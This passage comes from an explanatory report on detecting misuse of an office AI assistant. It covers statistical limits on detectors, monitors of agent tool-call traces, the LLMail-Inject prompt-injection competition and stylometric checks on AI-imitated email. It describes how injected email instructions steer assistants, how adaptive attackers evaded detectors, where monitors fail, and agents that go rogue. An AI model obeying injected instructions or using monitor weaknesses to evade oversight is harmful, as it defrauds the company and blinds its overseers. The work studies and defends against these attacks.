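Scoring accounts doesn't remove the base-rate problem either. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that hackers are such a small share of users that even someone flagged by a good detector may have no more than an even chance of being one. The article proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting is risky in office fraud because an alert at the end of the day may arrive after the payment has gone out.

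### The overlap limit

So far we have taken the detector's recall as given. But some attacks look so much like ordinary work that no detector can catch 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

A detector, however complicated inside, divides all possible log records into those it flags and those it doesn't. Its recall is the probability that harmful activity produces a record in the flagged group, and its false-positive rate is the probability that harmless activity does. The largest gap between those two probabilities that any division could achieve has a name, the total variation distance. It is 0 if harmful and harmless activity produce the same records equally often and 1 if they never produce the same record. It follows that, for any detector,

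recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

If the distance is 0.1 and the company accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, recall cannot exceed 10.1%. In the invented company, that means at most about one real detection every five days, among a thousand false alarms.

The result is much older than AI. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), which deals with AI-generated images, traces it to Le Cam's lemma, a theorem of statistics under which the two error rates must add up to at least 1 minus the distance. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies it to telling human from machine writing, and includes a proof that a detector can reach the limit in some constructed cases. In most real cases it can't come close at a low false-positive rate. Take a log that records only how many files Copilot opened, with invented percentages:

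| Files opened in one interaction | Harmless interactions | Harmful interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 80% | 70% |
| 6–20 | 15% | 19% |
| More than 20 | 5% | 11% |

The best rule flags every interaction with more than five files. Its recall is 30% and its false-positive rate is 20%, so the distance is 0.1. But no company could run a detector that flags a fifth of harmless work. To keep false positives to 0.1%, the company could investigate only one in fifty of the interactions with more than 20 files. Its recall would then be 0.22%, far below the 10.1% maximum that the distance allows. A detector would get close to that maximum only if a tenth of attacks left an unmistakable record and the rest looked entirely normal.

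### Getting around it

The distance depends on the log. Suppose an intruder asks for every supplier's bank details and Copilot happens to open the same files as on an ordinary day. In the audit record, which omits the wording, the distance between this request and the clerk's usual ones is close to zero. In the stored prompts it may be large. Adding a field to the log can increase the distance or leave it unchanged but can never reduce it, so the separation of text from audit records described in the previous section has a price in detection as well as a benefit for privacy. (A detector with more fields can still do worse in practice, because it has more to learn from the same number of examples.)

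Evidence also accumulates over repeated actions. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies to the pessimists that even if two sources are hard to tell apart from one sentence, the distance between collections of sentences approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow. In the file-count log, a harmless account would open more than five files about 80 times over 400 interactions, and a harmful one about 120 times. A threshold of 106 would flag about 94% of the harmful accounts and only about 0.1% of the harmless ones. The log caught almost nothing in single interactions, but it works well after 400 of them, provided that they are independent and that the intruder made them all. At 20 interactions a day, that takes four working weeks, so someone who takes over the clerk's account for one afternoon does not produce enough evidence.

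Detection is also harder because people differ. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argued that a university using software to flag AI-written coursework has no single "human" distribution to compare with. If it promises every student a low false-positive rate, the limit on recall depends on the innocent student whose writing is closest to a machine's. If that student's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from the machine's and the false-positive rate is at most 1% for every student, recall can't exceed 6%.

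Companies also have people whose normal work resembles misuse. A contract manager who compares prices across all suppliers does every day what the clerk would do only if she were stealing. If the logged activity of a tenth of staff were within a distance of 0.05 from that of theft, Garland's formula implies that a detector that caught 80% of theft would falsely flag at least 7.5% of harmless activity, averaged over all staff. Garland suggests remedies that include collecting richer evidence and building a profile of each student's writing. An employer is better placed than a university to build such profiles, since it may already have months of records for each account.

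Usually nobody can tell from a detector's poor results whether it has hit the overlap limit. If a classifier averages 55% accuracy on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions, the distance is at least 0.1, but it could be larger, because a better classifier might do better. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separates the part of a monitor's shortfall that no monitor could avoid from the part due to missing knowledge or unused evidence. In his tests on AI services that leak one customer's data to another, language models used as monitors often missed evidence that a 20-line program caught every time, and telling them what to check closed 61% of the gap. A company whose detector performs badly should therefore try a more specific question before it gives up on the log.

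### Objections to learned detection

Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked in *Outside the Closed World* why companies so rarely used learned anomaly detection when researchers had published so much about it. Their objections concern network traffic, but most also apply to office assistants.

The main difficulty is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has already seen than at finding new ones. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector learns mostly from ordinary activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious, which works only if the training examples cover nearly everything normal. Examples from office assistants don't, because people are still finding out what to use the assistants for. A typical company also has at most a few confirmed attacks to learn from.

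Sommer and Paxson recommended choosing a narrow target. A company can define what is normal if it is looking for accounts that look up many suppliers' bank details and then email someone outside the company, but a general search for unusual use of Copilot is close to hopeless. The company can also rehearse the narrower attack on a test account to get some labelled examples, though real intruders may behave differently.

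They also objected that errors do more harm in security than in most other uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, while a false security alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. The low base rate of misuse makes this problem worse for office assistants, and investigating a false alarm also means reading a colleague's prompts.

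I suspect the objection analysts feel most is what Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. A detector establishes that something is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is harmful. For example, a clerk whose activity is flagged as unusual may be covering for a sick colleague.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) measured a version of this gap in programs written by AI agents. A general monitor trained on normal runs caught most failures in two games and a simulated server system, but it also raised alarms in 52–69% of cases where a change had done no harm. A simpler rule that checked only whether the program was still succeeding missed less than a tenth of the failures and raised far fewer false alarms. This is good evidence for narrow targets where success is easy to observe. It is harder to apply to email, because a well-written fraudulent message would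 register as a success in the software that sent it.

Variation in normal activity is another difficulty. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that even basic features of network traffic vary widely over short periods. Office assistants also vary because the same request can produce different wording each time. This causes false alarms if a detector runs a request twice, with and without a suspicious email, and treats any difference as a sign of an injected instruction. Xu shows that this rule's false-positive rate equals the chance that two harmless runs differ, which for a language model can be close to 100%.

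Comparing selected parts is better but has limits. If a monitor compares ten parts of a reply and each differs harmlessly one time in five, it will flag 89% of harmless pairs. Comparing only the recipient and the bank account number would raise few false alarms, because these should rarely change between runs, but it would miss an instruction that makes a summary misleading.

Sommer and Paxson recommended looking at activity over longer periods to deal with variation from day to day. Scoring accounts instead of interactions is the same remedy.

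Their last major objection is that researchers can hardly test these systems properly. Realistic data contains private information, so its owners don't share it, and the public datasets of the time were artificial and about ten years old. Copilot records are at least as sensitive as network traffic, and I know of no reason to expect companies to publish them. Anyone buying a detector should therefore run it on the company's own logs for a few weeks and count the false alarms. This doesn't require any real attacks, though estimating recall is much harder.

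### When normal changes

A baseline describes past activity, and office assistants are changing quickly. Suppose the clerk is learning to use Copilot, and the number of files it opens for her grows by 3% each working day, from 10 to about 59 after 60 days. A detector with a fixed baseline of 10 and an alarm at twice that level flags her on day 24 and every working day after that. A second detector also has its alarm set at twice the baseline, but it moves the baseline 5% of the way towards each new day's figure. Her count never exceeds 1.6 times this moving baseline, so the second detector raises no alarm.

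The second detector is right to raise no alert if the growth comes from a clerk learning new software, but it would also raise none if someone were gradually collecting the company's contracts. Axelsson warned that an attacker could exploit this. No single update speed solves the problem, but a company can keep a slow baseline beside a fast one and have someone review accounts where the two differ widely. Many of those accounts will belong to people who have changed jobs.

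Updates to the assistant cause sudden changes in normal activity. When Microsoft adds a feature that sorts the inbox before anyone asks, thousands of accounts may start opening more emails on the same morning, and a detector that compares each account with its own history will flag them all. Comparing a purchasing clerk with other purchasing clerks filters out changes they all share. It also helps with new employees, who have no history of their own. Peer comparison works poorly for someone whose job no one else does, and it can hide an attack that reaches everyone at once, such as a poisoned document that the whole department's assistants read.

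### Which of the four cases should leave a trace

Account takeover should be the easiest to detect. The intruder doesn't know the clerk's habits, probably uses another device, and has to search for information that she already knows. These differences move the account's activity away from her baseline, and a long search gives a detector many observations to combine. But an intruder who already knows which invoice to target may need only one ordinary request.

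Misuse by an employee is harder to detect because the best available baseline is the thief's own behaviour. If the clerk collects prices from suppliers she has never dealt with, this should stand out against both her own past activity and her peers'. If the contract manager does the same, it will not stand out against either, because the theft and the job produce the same records. The theft differs from the job in what happens to the prices afterwards, which may leave a trace in email or file-transfer logs but not in Copilot's.

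The trace left by an indirect prompt injection depends almost entirely on the hidden instruction. If the instruction makes the assistant search the mailbox and send the results to a new address, the sequence of actions changes, and a profile of the assistant has a fair chance of catching it even in a single interaction. An instruction to slant a summary affects only the text, so the distance from normal activity in the audit record is close to zero and a detector's recall can barely exceed its false-positive rate, unless Microsoft's own injection detector has already marked the email, because the record includes that mark.

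An action that nobody asked for may not be statistically unusual, even if the log is complete. If the clerk's agent often misreads vague instructions such as "sort this out", the misreadings are part of its baseline. They are errors because the agent's actions don't match what she meant, but the log contains at most her words and its actions. A better safeguard is an explicit rule, such as requiring the clerk's approval before the agent agrees to any price above the one in the contract.

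## Experiments on detecting abnormal agent behaviour and injected instructions

Researchers have tested detectors on the actions an agent takes and on the emails it reads. The best detectors caught more than 90% of attacks but also flagged several per cent of harmless items. That is far too many for a company where one interaction in 100,000 is harmful, as in the previous section's example.

### What a trace contains

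A trace is the ordered list of an agent's tool calls, with the input and output of each. If the purchasing clerk asks an agent to answer her supplier, a simplified trace might be:

| Step | Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search mail | "Hansen delivery" | Four messages |
| 2 | Open file | Supply contract 2026 | Text of the contract |
| 3 | Draft email | Messages and contract | Draft reply |
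| 4 | Ask for approval | Draft reply | Approved |
| 5 | Send email | Hansen's address, draft reply | Sent |

A company can record traces inside the agent's software or at a gateway, a program that every call from the agent to its tools passes through. Copilot's audit record contains less than these traces, since it names the plugins Copilot used but not what Copilot sent to them.

The simplest way to score a trace is to check it against fixed rules, such as the earlier rule that approval must come before sending. Rules can also limit values, for example by allowing only recipients already in the thread.

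A statistical model learns the usual order from past traces instead. Suppose that in the clerk's records, a search leads to an opened file 60% of the time, an opened file to a draft 80%, a draft to an approval request 90%, and an approval to a sent email 95%. The model can score each transition by its surprise, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the transition's probability. The four transitions in the table total about 1.3 bits. If the agent sent an email straight after searching, which happens once in a thousand searches, that transition alone would score about 10 bits. A graph model also links steps that aren't next to each other, for example when text from the contract in step 2 reappears in the email in step 5.

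A language model can also check the whole trace for actions that don't fit the request. This requires no record of past behaviour, but each check takes another model call.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs and classes only nine of them as anomaly detection. Three of the nine look for explicit signals, such as unusual timing or an agent that keeps repeating the same calls. The other six compare the trace with its context, such as the agent's task or safety requirements, mostly using language models. Only four of the nine can flag an anomaly while the agent is still working. The other five need the finished trace, so they would flag a fraudulent email only after the agent had sent it.

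### A profile built from tool calls

*TraceAegis* combines a learned order of steps with a language model's judgement. It uses harmless traces to work out which tools depend on which. One of its two test agents sorts hospital patients by looking up valid symptom keywords, asking which departments are suitable, and fetching a checklist from each. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent may fetch the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists in either order. Because both orders occur in normal traces, the system puts the two departments on the same level and ignores their order. It then splits the trace into one short path per department.

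Next, a language model turns each path into a rule. A path in which knee pain led to orthopaedics becomes "knee pain → orthopaedics", which then merges with a similar rule for arm pain. To check a new trace, the system splits it into paths the same way and flags it if any path is unfamiliar. Otherwise, the language model compares the trace's conditions with the rules. Foot pain that leads to the ear, nose and throat department therefore raises an alarm even though the calls came in a normal order.

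New traces can add relationships between tools to the profile but never remove them. If an attack gets into the training data, its sequence of tool calls would therefore remain permitted until somebody rebuilds the profile.

The other test agent, whose job is close to the clerk's, handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. It determines whether the equipment or the services division is responsible, whether the budget counts as small or large, and which purchasing method applies, then submits the request. For each agent, the researchers generated 1,300 harmless traces from invented patients or purchases, and 300 abnormal ones.

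Half of the abnormal traces followed a path that never occurs in normal work. In these, either the user asked for something outside the agent's job, such as searching the disk for sensitive files, or a tool returned a malicious instruction. The other half followed a normal path with the wrong content. For example, a patient with back pain was sent to psychiatry, and a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, was sent to the equipment division.

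As a baseline, the researchers had each language model judge the traces without the profile. They published precision, recall and accuracy but no false-positive rate. Their figures fit a test on 300 harmless and 300 abnormal traces per agent, however, so the rate can be worked out. For the two models that did best overall, it comes to:

| Agent and language model | Recall, model alone | False positives, model alone | Recall with profile | False positives with profile |
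|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 2% | 97% | 8% |
| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 2% | 93% | 6% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 4% | 93% | 7% |

The profile raised recall in all four cases and false alarms in three. Its biggest gain was on purchases that went to the wrong place. GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of these 150 traces on its own and 130 with the profile. A model without information about the company has little basis for identifying which division handles supplier audits. With the profile, the only purchasing traces GPT-OSS-120B missed were the remaining 20 in this group.

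The results depend heavily on the language model that writes and checks the rules. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the same method flagged 36% of the harmless hospital traces. The results depend even more on splitting traces into short paths. Without that step, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B on the hospital traces fell from 95% to 42%, worse than random guessing. The method had merged rules for different departments, including one that mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology.

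*TraceAegis* also reports a test at a technology company, on an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. Staff posing as attackers changed the order of the stages or the content of a step, and the system detected 132 of 140 such cases. The paper calls this 94.3% accuracy, but it is recall, because all 140 cases were attacks. Without a count of false alarms on the agent's ordinary work, we can't tell whether the detector would be practical for the company to use.

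The traces in the hospital data also differed in length. Harmless traces averaged 4.7 calls, while the two kinds of abnormal trace averaged 3.4 and 6.6. Simply counting calls might have caught some of the anomalies, but a real attacker has no reason to make an unusual number of calls.

### Does the detector need the wording?

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measures how much worse a detector performs when it can't read what passes between an agent and its tools. The main dataset has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks such as managing a calendar, handling files and searching the web. The attacks altered the tools' inputs, their outputs or, in 82% of cases, both.

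The study scores detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Detectors that used only the tool names, the length of each response and a coded fingerprint of the inputs reached about 0.64. Detectors that used the text itself, converted into numbers that represent its meaning, reached 0.89, and the best of them reached 0.975. Copilot's audit record contains more information than the first set of inputs but less than the second, because it can name the files but omits the wording. The results are still good evidence that a company relying on that record alone will detect attacks much less accurately than it could with the text.

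The best detector in Zavrak's main test ignored the order of the tool calls and pooled the text of the whole session. This seems to contradict *TraceAegis*, which performed far worse without its ordered paths. The results probably differ because the studies used different attacks. Zavrak's attacks mostly replaced the content of tool calls and kept their order, while half of the anomalies in *TraceAegis* took unfamiliar paths, and its two agents normally followed a fixed order. A detector for an office agent probably needs to use both the content and the order of calls.

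Zavrak also found a fault that may affect many other studies. Researchers usually divide their sessions at random into a training set and a test set, so sessions of the same task end up in both. A classifier can then identify the task from its tools and base its prediction on whether that task's training sessions were mostly attacked. When Zavrak kept all the sessions of a task in the same set, the AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.640 without wording and from 0.992 to 0.891 with it. Anyone reading a vendor's results should ask how the vendor divided its sessions.

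Even the stricter figures call for caution. An AUROC of 0.975 is a poor guide to recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is what an analyst cares about. The harmless sessions came from eight language models, while the attacks all targeted one, so the detectors may have partly learned to recognise that model. The detectors also classify a session only after it ends, so they are better suited to investigating incidents than to stopping an email.

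### Language models as readers of traces

In *StepShield* (2026), a language model that read agents' traces caught 95.4% of those in which the agent had gone rogue and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. On the same traces, a detector that matched fixed patterns caught 86% of the rogue ones but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, too many for it to be useful.

In that test, 8.1% of the traces were harmful, so about 60% of the language model's alerts were correct. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic share, but it is extremely high for an office assistant. If one trace in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be correct.

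Learned classifiers can have the same problem. Zavrak cites one, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that flagged 66.7% of harmless data. Zavrak also cites a more encouraging study by Pathak and colleagues, one of the nine in the survey. Their classifier used 16 measurements per trace to detect up to 98% of silent failures, in which an agent goes wrong without producing an error. But it learned from labelled failures, and a company that has just introduced an agent has few of those.

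*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) gave language models logs of computer activity to examine for attacks. When a model correctly recognised an attack, its explanation was usually accurate. But the models also flagged a lot of harmless activity, and their explanations suggest that they overreact to odd names and large volumes. The logs were not agent traces, but models monitoring office assistants might raise similar false alarms, because a purchasing department's ordinary work at the end of the quarter involves many odd names and large volumes.

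An agent's own mistakes can also produce abnormal traces. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a model to catch mistakes such as inventing an input for a tool, getting stuck in a loop, or repeating completed work. The model checks the trace periodically as the agent works and stops the agent before its next step if it detects a mistake. A monitor can detect some of these mistakes, such as loops, without knowing what the user wanted. It may not be able to detect the unwanted price increase from the earlier example this way.

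### Looking for instructions in incoming email

Classifiers can also check an email for hidden instructions before the assistant acts on them. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public test on email, a competition to attack a simulated email assistant. Each participant wrote an email, which the system added to a mailbox of invented messages. A simulated user then made a fixed request, such as asking for a summary of the latest emails. The participant won if their email made the assistant send a message to a given address without the user asking for it and without the defence detecting the attack. In the variant that sounds hardest, the assistant also had to reveal a profit forecast from another email.

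The competition ran in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025. Its 839 participants made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 different texts. Fewer than 1% of the attempts in the first round succeeded completely. The emails that escaped detection were also less effective. They made the assistant call its email tool in about 4% of cases, compared with 19% for those that a defence detected.

The organisers tested several kinds of detector. A text classifier uses only the wording of the email. TaskTracker compares the language model's internal activity before and after it reads the email, since a large change suggests that the model has taken on a new task. Only the model's operator can use this method, so a company that subscribes to Copilot can't add it. A third detector uses a separate language model to assess the email.

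After the competition, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on all the attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool (25,323 from the first round and 3,688 from the second). To measure false positives, they used 1,000 emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose staff email is now a standard research collection.

| Detector | Recall, first round | Recall, second round | False positives, Enron |
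|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (two versions) | 60–68% | 43–49% | 0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76% | 90% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
| Alarm if any of them flags | 99.8% | – | 10.0% |

Recall and false positives come from separate tests, possibly with different alarm thresholds, so a row doesn't necessarily describe one working detector. The zero false-positive result is also uncertain, because if a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 emails, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

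Attackers who could adapt to a detector often got past it. In the profit-forecast variant against GPT-4o-mini, the share of teams that eventually succeeded ranged from 32% when the detector was a language model acting as judge to 60% when it was a text classifier.

Text classifiers have trouble with email because ordinary office messages are full of instructions. "Please send the report to Anna" could be a routine request from a colleague or an attack by a stranger. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a detector should instead check whether an instruction addresses the user or the assistant, whether the action fits the current task, and whether the user asked for it. The last two checks need the user's prompt as well as the email, so a mail filter that inspects messages on arrival can't make them.

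Earlier tests had made defences look better than the competition did. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, followed fewer than 5% of the attacks in earlier benchmarks but 32% of those from the competition. GPT-5 followed at most 0.2% of attacks in earlier tests of agents and about 23% in the competition. The earlier benchmarks used a few fixed templates, while many of the competition's emails read like ordinary office mail.

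Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which also makes the text classifier, Prompt Shield, so the study is not independent. Bias in Microsoft's favour seems unlikely, though, because the result reflects poorly on the company. Microsoft won't release the classifier, but the researchers published its output for every submission, so others can check the recall figures. Abdelnabi and colleagues don't say whether Prompt Shield also sets the injection flag in Copilot's audit records. If it does, a flag set to "false" is only weak evidence that no injection occurred.

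There seems to be no newer test of injection classifiers on office email by researchers with no stake in the products. Zavrak's university study is newer and independent, but it tests whole sessions of tool calls, and an injected email is only one possible cause of an abnormal session.

### How the tests differ from an office

All of these anomalies were artificial. *TraceAegis* made its anomalies by slightly changing normal tasks, so its recall was measured on errors the researchers thought of. The competition's attacks were more varied because people wrote them, but they all aimed to send an unauthorised email. An instruction to slant a summary or leave out a warning wouldn't have counted as a success, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether such instructions can be detected.

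The harmless data may matter even more. Abdelnabi and colleagues first set up their detectors on invented emails, where the language model acting as judge raised no false alarms. It flagged 5% of the Enron emails, which are longer and contain forwarded threads, signatures and replies between the lines. *TraceAegis* uses invented patients and purchase requests, and hasn't had a comparable test on real ones. Even the Enron emails predate AI assistants by about two decades, so they contain no AI-written drafts or automatic summaries.

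Repeated tasks are a less serious flaw in tests of some agents than of others. The purchasing agent in *TraceAegis* handles similar requests all day, so a test with similar requests is realistic. A general assistant gets new tasks all the time, so the lower of Zavrak's two figures is the one to expect.

Suppose the clerk receives 60 harmless emails a day. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector flags three of them. In a company with 10,000 such employees, that is 30,000 false alarms a day, more than any security team could investigate. Whether the clerk could put up with three depends on what the assistant does with a flagged email. She may hardly notice if it merely asks before acting on the email, but if it refuses to read it, she will probably look for a way to turn the detector off.

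*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with finding unapproved agents on company computers, makes a similar distinction. A false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to review, but a notice that an innocent user has to acknowledge also reduces that user's trust in the detector. The paper also describes a case that behavioural data could not resolve. An approved program and an unapproved agent ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections, differing only in which outside service they contacted. A detector that looked only at behaviour had to flag both or neither. The solution was to check the identity of the service, which is a fact about authorisation rather than behaviour.

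### Why an agent with a fixed job is easier to profile

The hospital agent always works through the same three stages, and the vulnerability agent through the same five. A few hundred traces can cover nearly everything such an agent normally does. A general office assistant can combine its tools much more freely. With 30 tools there are 27,000 possible sequences of three calls, and no one can list in advance the small share that will occur. A detector that flags every unfamiliar path, as *TraceAegis* does, would keep flagging harmless work.

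A company can estimate how often before it buys anything. By a standard statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next trace follows a new path is roughly the share of recorded traces whose path occurred only once. If 1,000 recorded traces include 200 such paths, about 20% of new traces will be unfamiliar, and a rule that flags unfamiliar paths will have a false-positive rate of nearly 20%. For an agent with only three one-off paths, the figure would be 0.3%. (The estimate assumes that the work itself doesn't change.)

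The values are also easier to learn for a narrow agent. A purchasing agent writes to suppliers about orders, so an email to a private address is suspicious, whereas the clerk's general assistant may write to her dentist. Alerts from a narrow agent are easier to interpret as well. An agent that sorts patients doesn't need to search a disk for sensitive files, but a general assistant might do so because its user needs them.

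Even with a general assistant, a company can follow Sommer and Paxson's advice to choose a narrow target, such as traces that end in an email to a supplier about payment. The last steps of these traces should nearly always look alike: the bank details match the supplier's record, the recipient comes from the existing thread, and the clerk approves the email before it goes out.

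## Experiments on telling a user's own writing from an AI imitation

An intruder who takes over an employee's email account can write to her real contacts from her real address, so researchers have tried to catch such emails by comparing them with her usual writing. Before language models, this worked moderately well, though mostly when the researchers also used clues other than style. In most tests, language models are mediocre at imitating ordinary people's writing. But detection is harder now because honest employees also send AI-written email, so an unfamiliar style is no longer much reason for suspicion.

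### How authorship verification works

Stylometry is the use of measurable writing habits to identify or verify an author. Authorship verification is the branch used to determine whether the same person wrote two sets of text. For the clerk, one set is email she certainly wrote, ideally before she had an AI assistant, and the other is the email in question.

A program first counts features in both sets. Function words, such as "the", "but" and "although", are a common choice because people need them whatever the subject and rarely think about them. Programs also count character sequences, which are short runs of letters, spaces and punctuation. These capture word endings, contractions and habitual phrases without anyone having to list them. Programs count commas and semicolons too, and note whether an email opens with "Hi Anna" or "Dear Ms Hansen".

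Two people who write about the same delivery will share many topic words, which can make their writing look alike. Three of the six methods in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) address this by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels. "We need the revised contract by Friday" becomes roughly "We VERB the ADJECTIVE NOUN by NOUN", which keeps the grammar and hides the topic.

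The program then turns the differences into a score. In this simple version, with invented figures, it divides each difference by the feature's usual spread (the standard deviation) among the clerk's colleagues:

| Feature, per 1,000 words | Clerk's emails | Spread among colleagues | Questioned emails | Difference ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 48 | 8 | 60 | 1.5 |
| "but" | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
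| Commas | 40 | 12 | 58 | 1.5 |
| Contractions | 22 | 8 | 2 | 2.5 |

The average is about 1.9. The company compares this with a threshold, which it sets using pairs of texts of known authorship. If two batches of email by one person usually differ by about 0.8 and batches by two different people by about 1.6, a threshold of 1.2 would be sensible, and the program would classify these emails as not written by the clerk.

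Newer systems replace the hand-picked features with a neural network trained to convert each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts by the same person end up close together. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested one such network, LUAR, on product reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. On average, two reviews were 0.20 apart if they were by the same person and 0.37 apart if they were by different people. A threshold of about 0.26 separated the two groups best, though they still overlapped.

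Scores like these mean little without a floor and a ceiling for comparison. *PersonalBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI writing tools based on authorship verification, has a floor of 0.626 and a ceiling of 0.756. A tool that scores 0.70 is therefore more than halfway from the floor to the ceiling, though the score looks mediocre on its own.

Counting features can also miss how a writer uses them. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell the two apart because she used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

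### Why short business emails are hard

If the clerk writes "but" nine times per 1,000 words, a 60-word email from her will contain it 0.54 times on average, and more than half of her emails of that length won't contain it at all. An email that contains it once has a rate of 17 per 1,000, nearly twice her average. Neither result is evidence of whether she wrote the email, and most other function words are even rarer.

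Stringhini and Thonnard (2014), in *That Ain't You*, cite 250 words as the minimum for reliably identifying a writer. Of the Enron emails they studied, 78% were shorter than that and half were under 100 words. Duman, Kalkan Cakmakci and colleagues (2016), in *EmailProfiler*, cite a minimum of 500 words, and found that many of their volunteers' emails had little or no text in the body.

Business email is also formulaic, and nobody can identify the author of a sentence like "Please find attached the revised schedule". The clerk writes differently to her manager than to a driver who is late, and other people wrote much of the quoted text below her reply. An analyst can pool ten short emails to get a usable sample, but a payment fraud may take only one email.

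### Profiling senders before language models

Stringhini and Thonnard's system, IdentityMailer, dealt with short emails by adding other habits to the profile. It checked each message against the account's profile before the message left the company. If the message didn't fit, the system would ask the sender to confirm her identity, for example with a code sent to her phone, and would discard the message if she couldn't.

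The profile used nearly 500 general measures of writing, including 344 function words, plus 46 words typical of Enron's business. It also covered when the user sent email, to whom, and which websites she linked to. For every email by the user, the system took one by somebody else, and a standard classifier learned which habits set the user apart. Habits that everyone in the company shared therefore had little effect on its decisions.

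Stringhini and Thonnard tested this on 126,075 emails by 148 Enron employees. The results improved with the number of emails a user had sent:

| Emails sent by the user | Recall | False-positive rate | False-positive rate, writing habits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 12 (8%) | 22% |
| 8,000 | 96% | 1 in 58 (1.7%) | 9.8% |

At an assumed 33 emails a day, an office worker would have to confirm her identity on her phone nearly three times a day after six weeks, and about every other day after a year. If the system used only her writing style, she would have to do so seven times a day at first. The style features evidently helped, but they were not enough on their own.

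These figures may also make detection look somewhat more accurate than it is. The researchers split each user's emails at random into training and test sets, so messages from one thread could end up in both. Zavrak later found the same fault in tests on agent traces.

To simulate attacks, the researchers took real spam and phishing emails, including 546 carefully targeted ones, and changed the sender's name to each Enron employee's in turn. The system caught about 90% of them for users with 1,000 sent emails. But criminals had written these messages for other companies, so they were bound to differ from Enron employees' emails. When the researchers altered the targeted emails to match the supposed sender's habits, the share caught fell to about 82%.

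Duman and colleagues' EmailProfiler ran on the recipient's side, so it could protect people even if the sender's employer had installed no such system. It used 222 features of an email's text and technical headers, and needed at least 50 earlier emails from a sender. Twenty volunteers, all computer science and bioinformatics academics, ran it on their own mailboxes so that the researchers never had to read the mail.

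Across 215 profiles, accuracy averaged 93% and ranged from 67% to 100%. The paper's conclusion gives an average of 98%, which doesn't match its results. Accuracy combines false alarms and missed impostors. If the two error rates were equal, the system would flag about one genuine email in 14. The "impostors" were other correspondents, and the test included no real phishing. Some header features, such as the originating address, help more against a forged sender than against an intruder in the real account.

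### What language models changed

The intruder no longer has to study the clerk's habits himself. He can give a model some of her sent mail, or use the writing instructions she has saved in her own assistant. A later section covers demonstrations of this kind of fraud.

The change to the clerk's legitimate email may matter more. IdentityMailer added every confirmed message to the user's profile. If the clerk starts sending Copilot's drafts and confirms them when asked, her profile will gradually shift toward Copilot's style, and an intruder who also uses Copilot will match it. If the company instead freezes the profile at her pre-Copilot writing, every draft she sends risks a false alarm. Once her whole department uses Copilot, its habits no longer distinguish one employee from another, which leaves fewer habits for a system to detect them by.

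A similar problem arises when executives have assistants who write email for them, as they often do, because those emails would trigger alarms. Stringhini and Thonnard suggested learning a separate profile for each person who uses the account. A company could also keep one profile of the clerk's own writing and another of her Copilot drafts. That would reduce the false alarms, but an intruder who had Copilot write the fraudulent email would also match the second profile.

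*Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) revived the idea of a profile for each sender and used GPT-4 to rewrite 369 genuine emails as test material. The rewrites were longer and more formal, and the study labelled them all inauthentic. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect a change of style, but in an office where people ask an assistant to polish their email, a classifier trained this way would learn to treat polishing as a sign of fraud.

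Language models have also improved authorship verification. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to words to measure how well the style of one text carries over to another. The method needs no training on labelled authors and works better with larger models, so progress in language models could help the company detect imitations as well as help an intruder write them.

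### How well models imitate ordinary people

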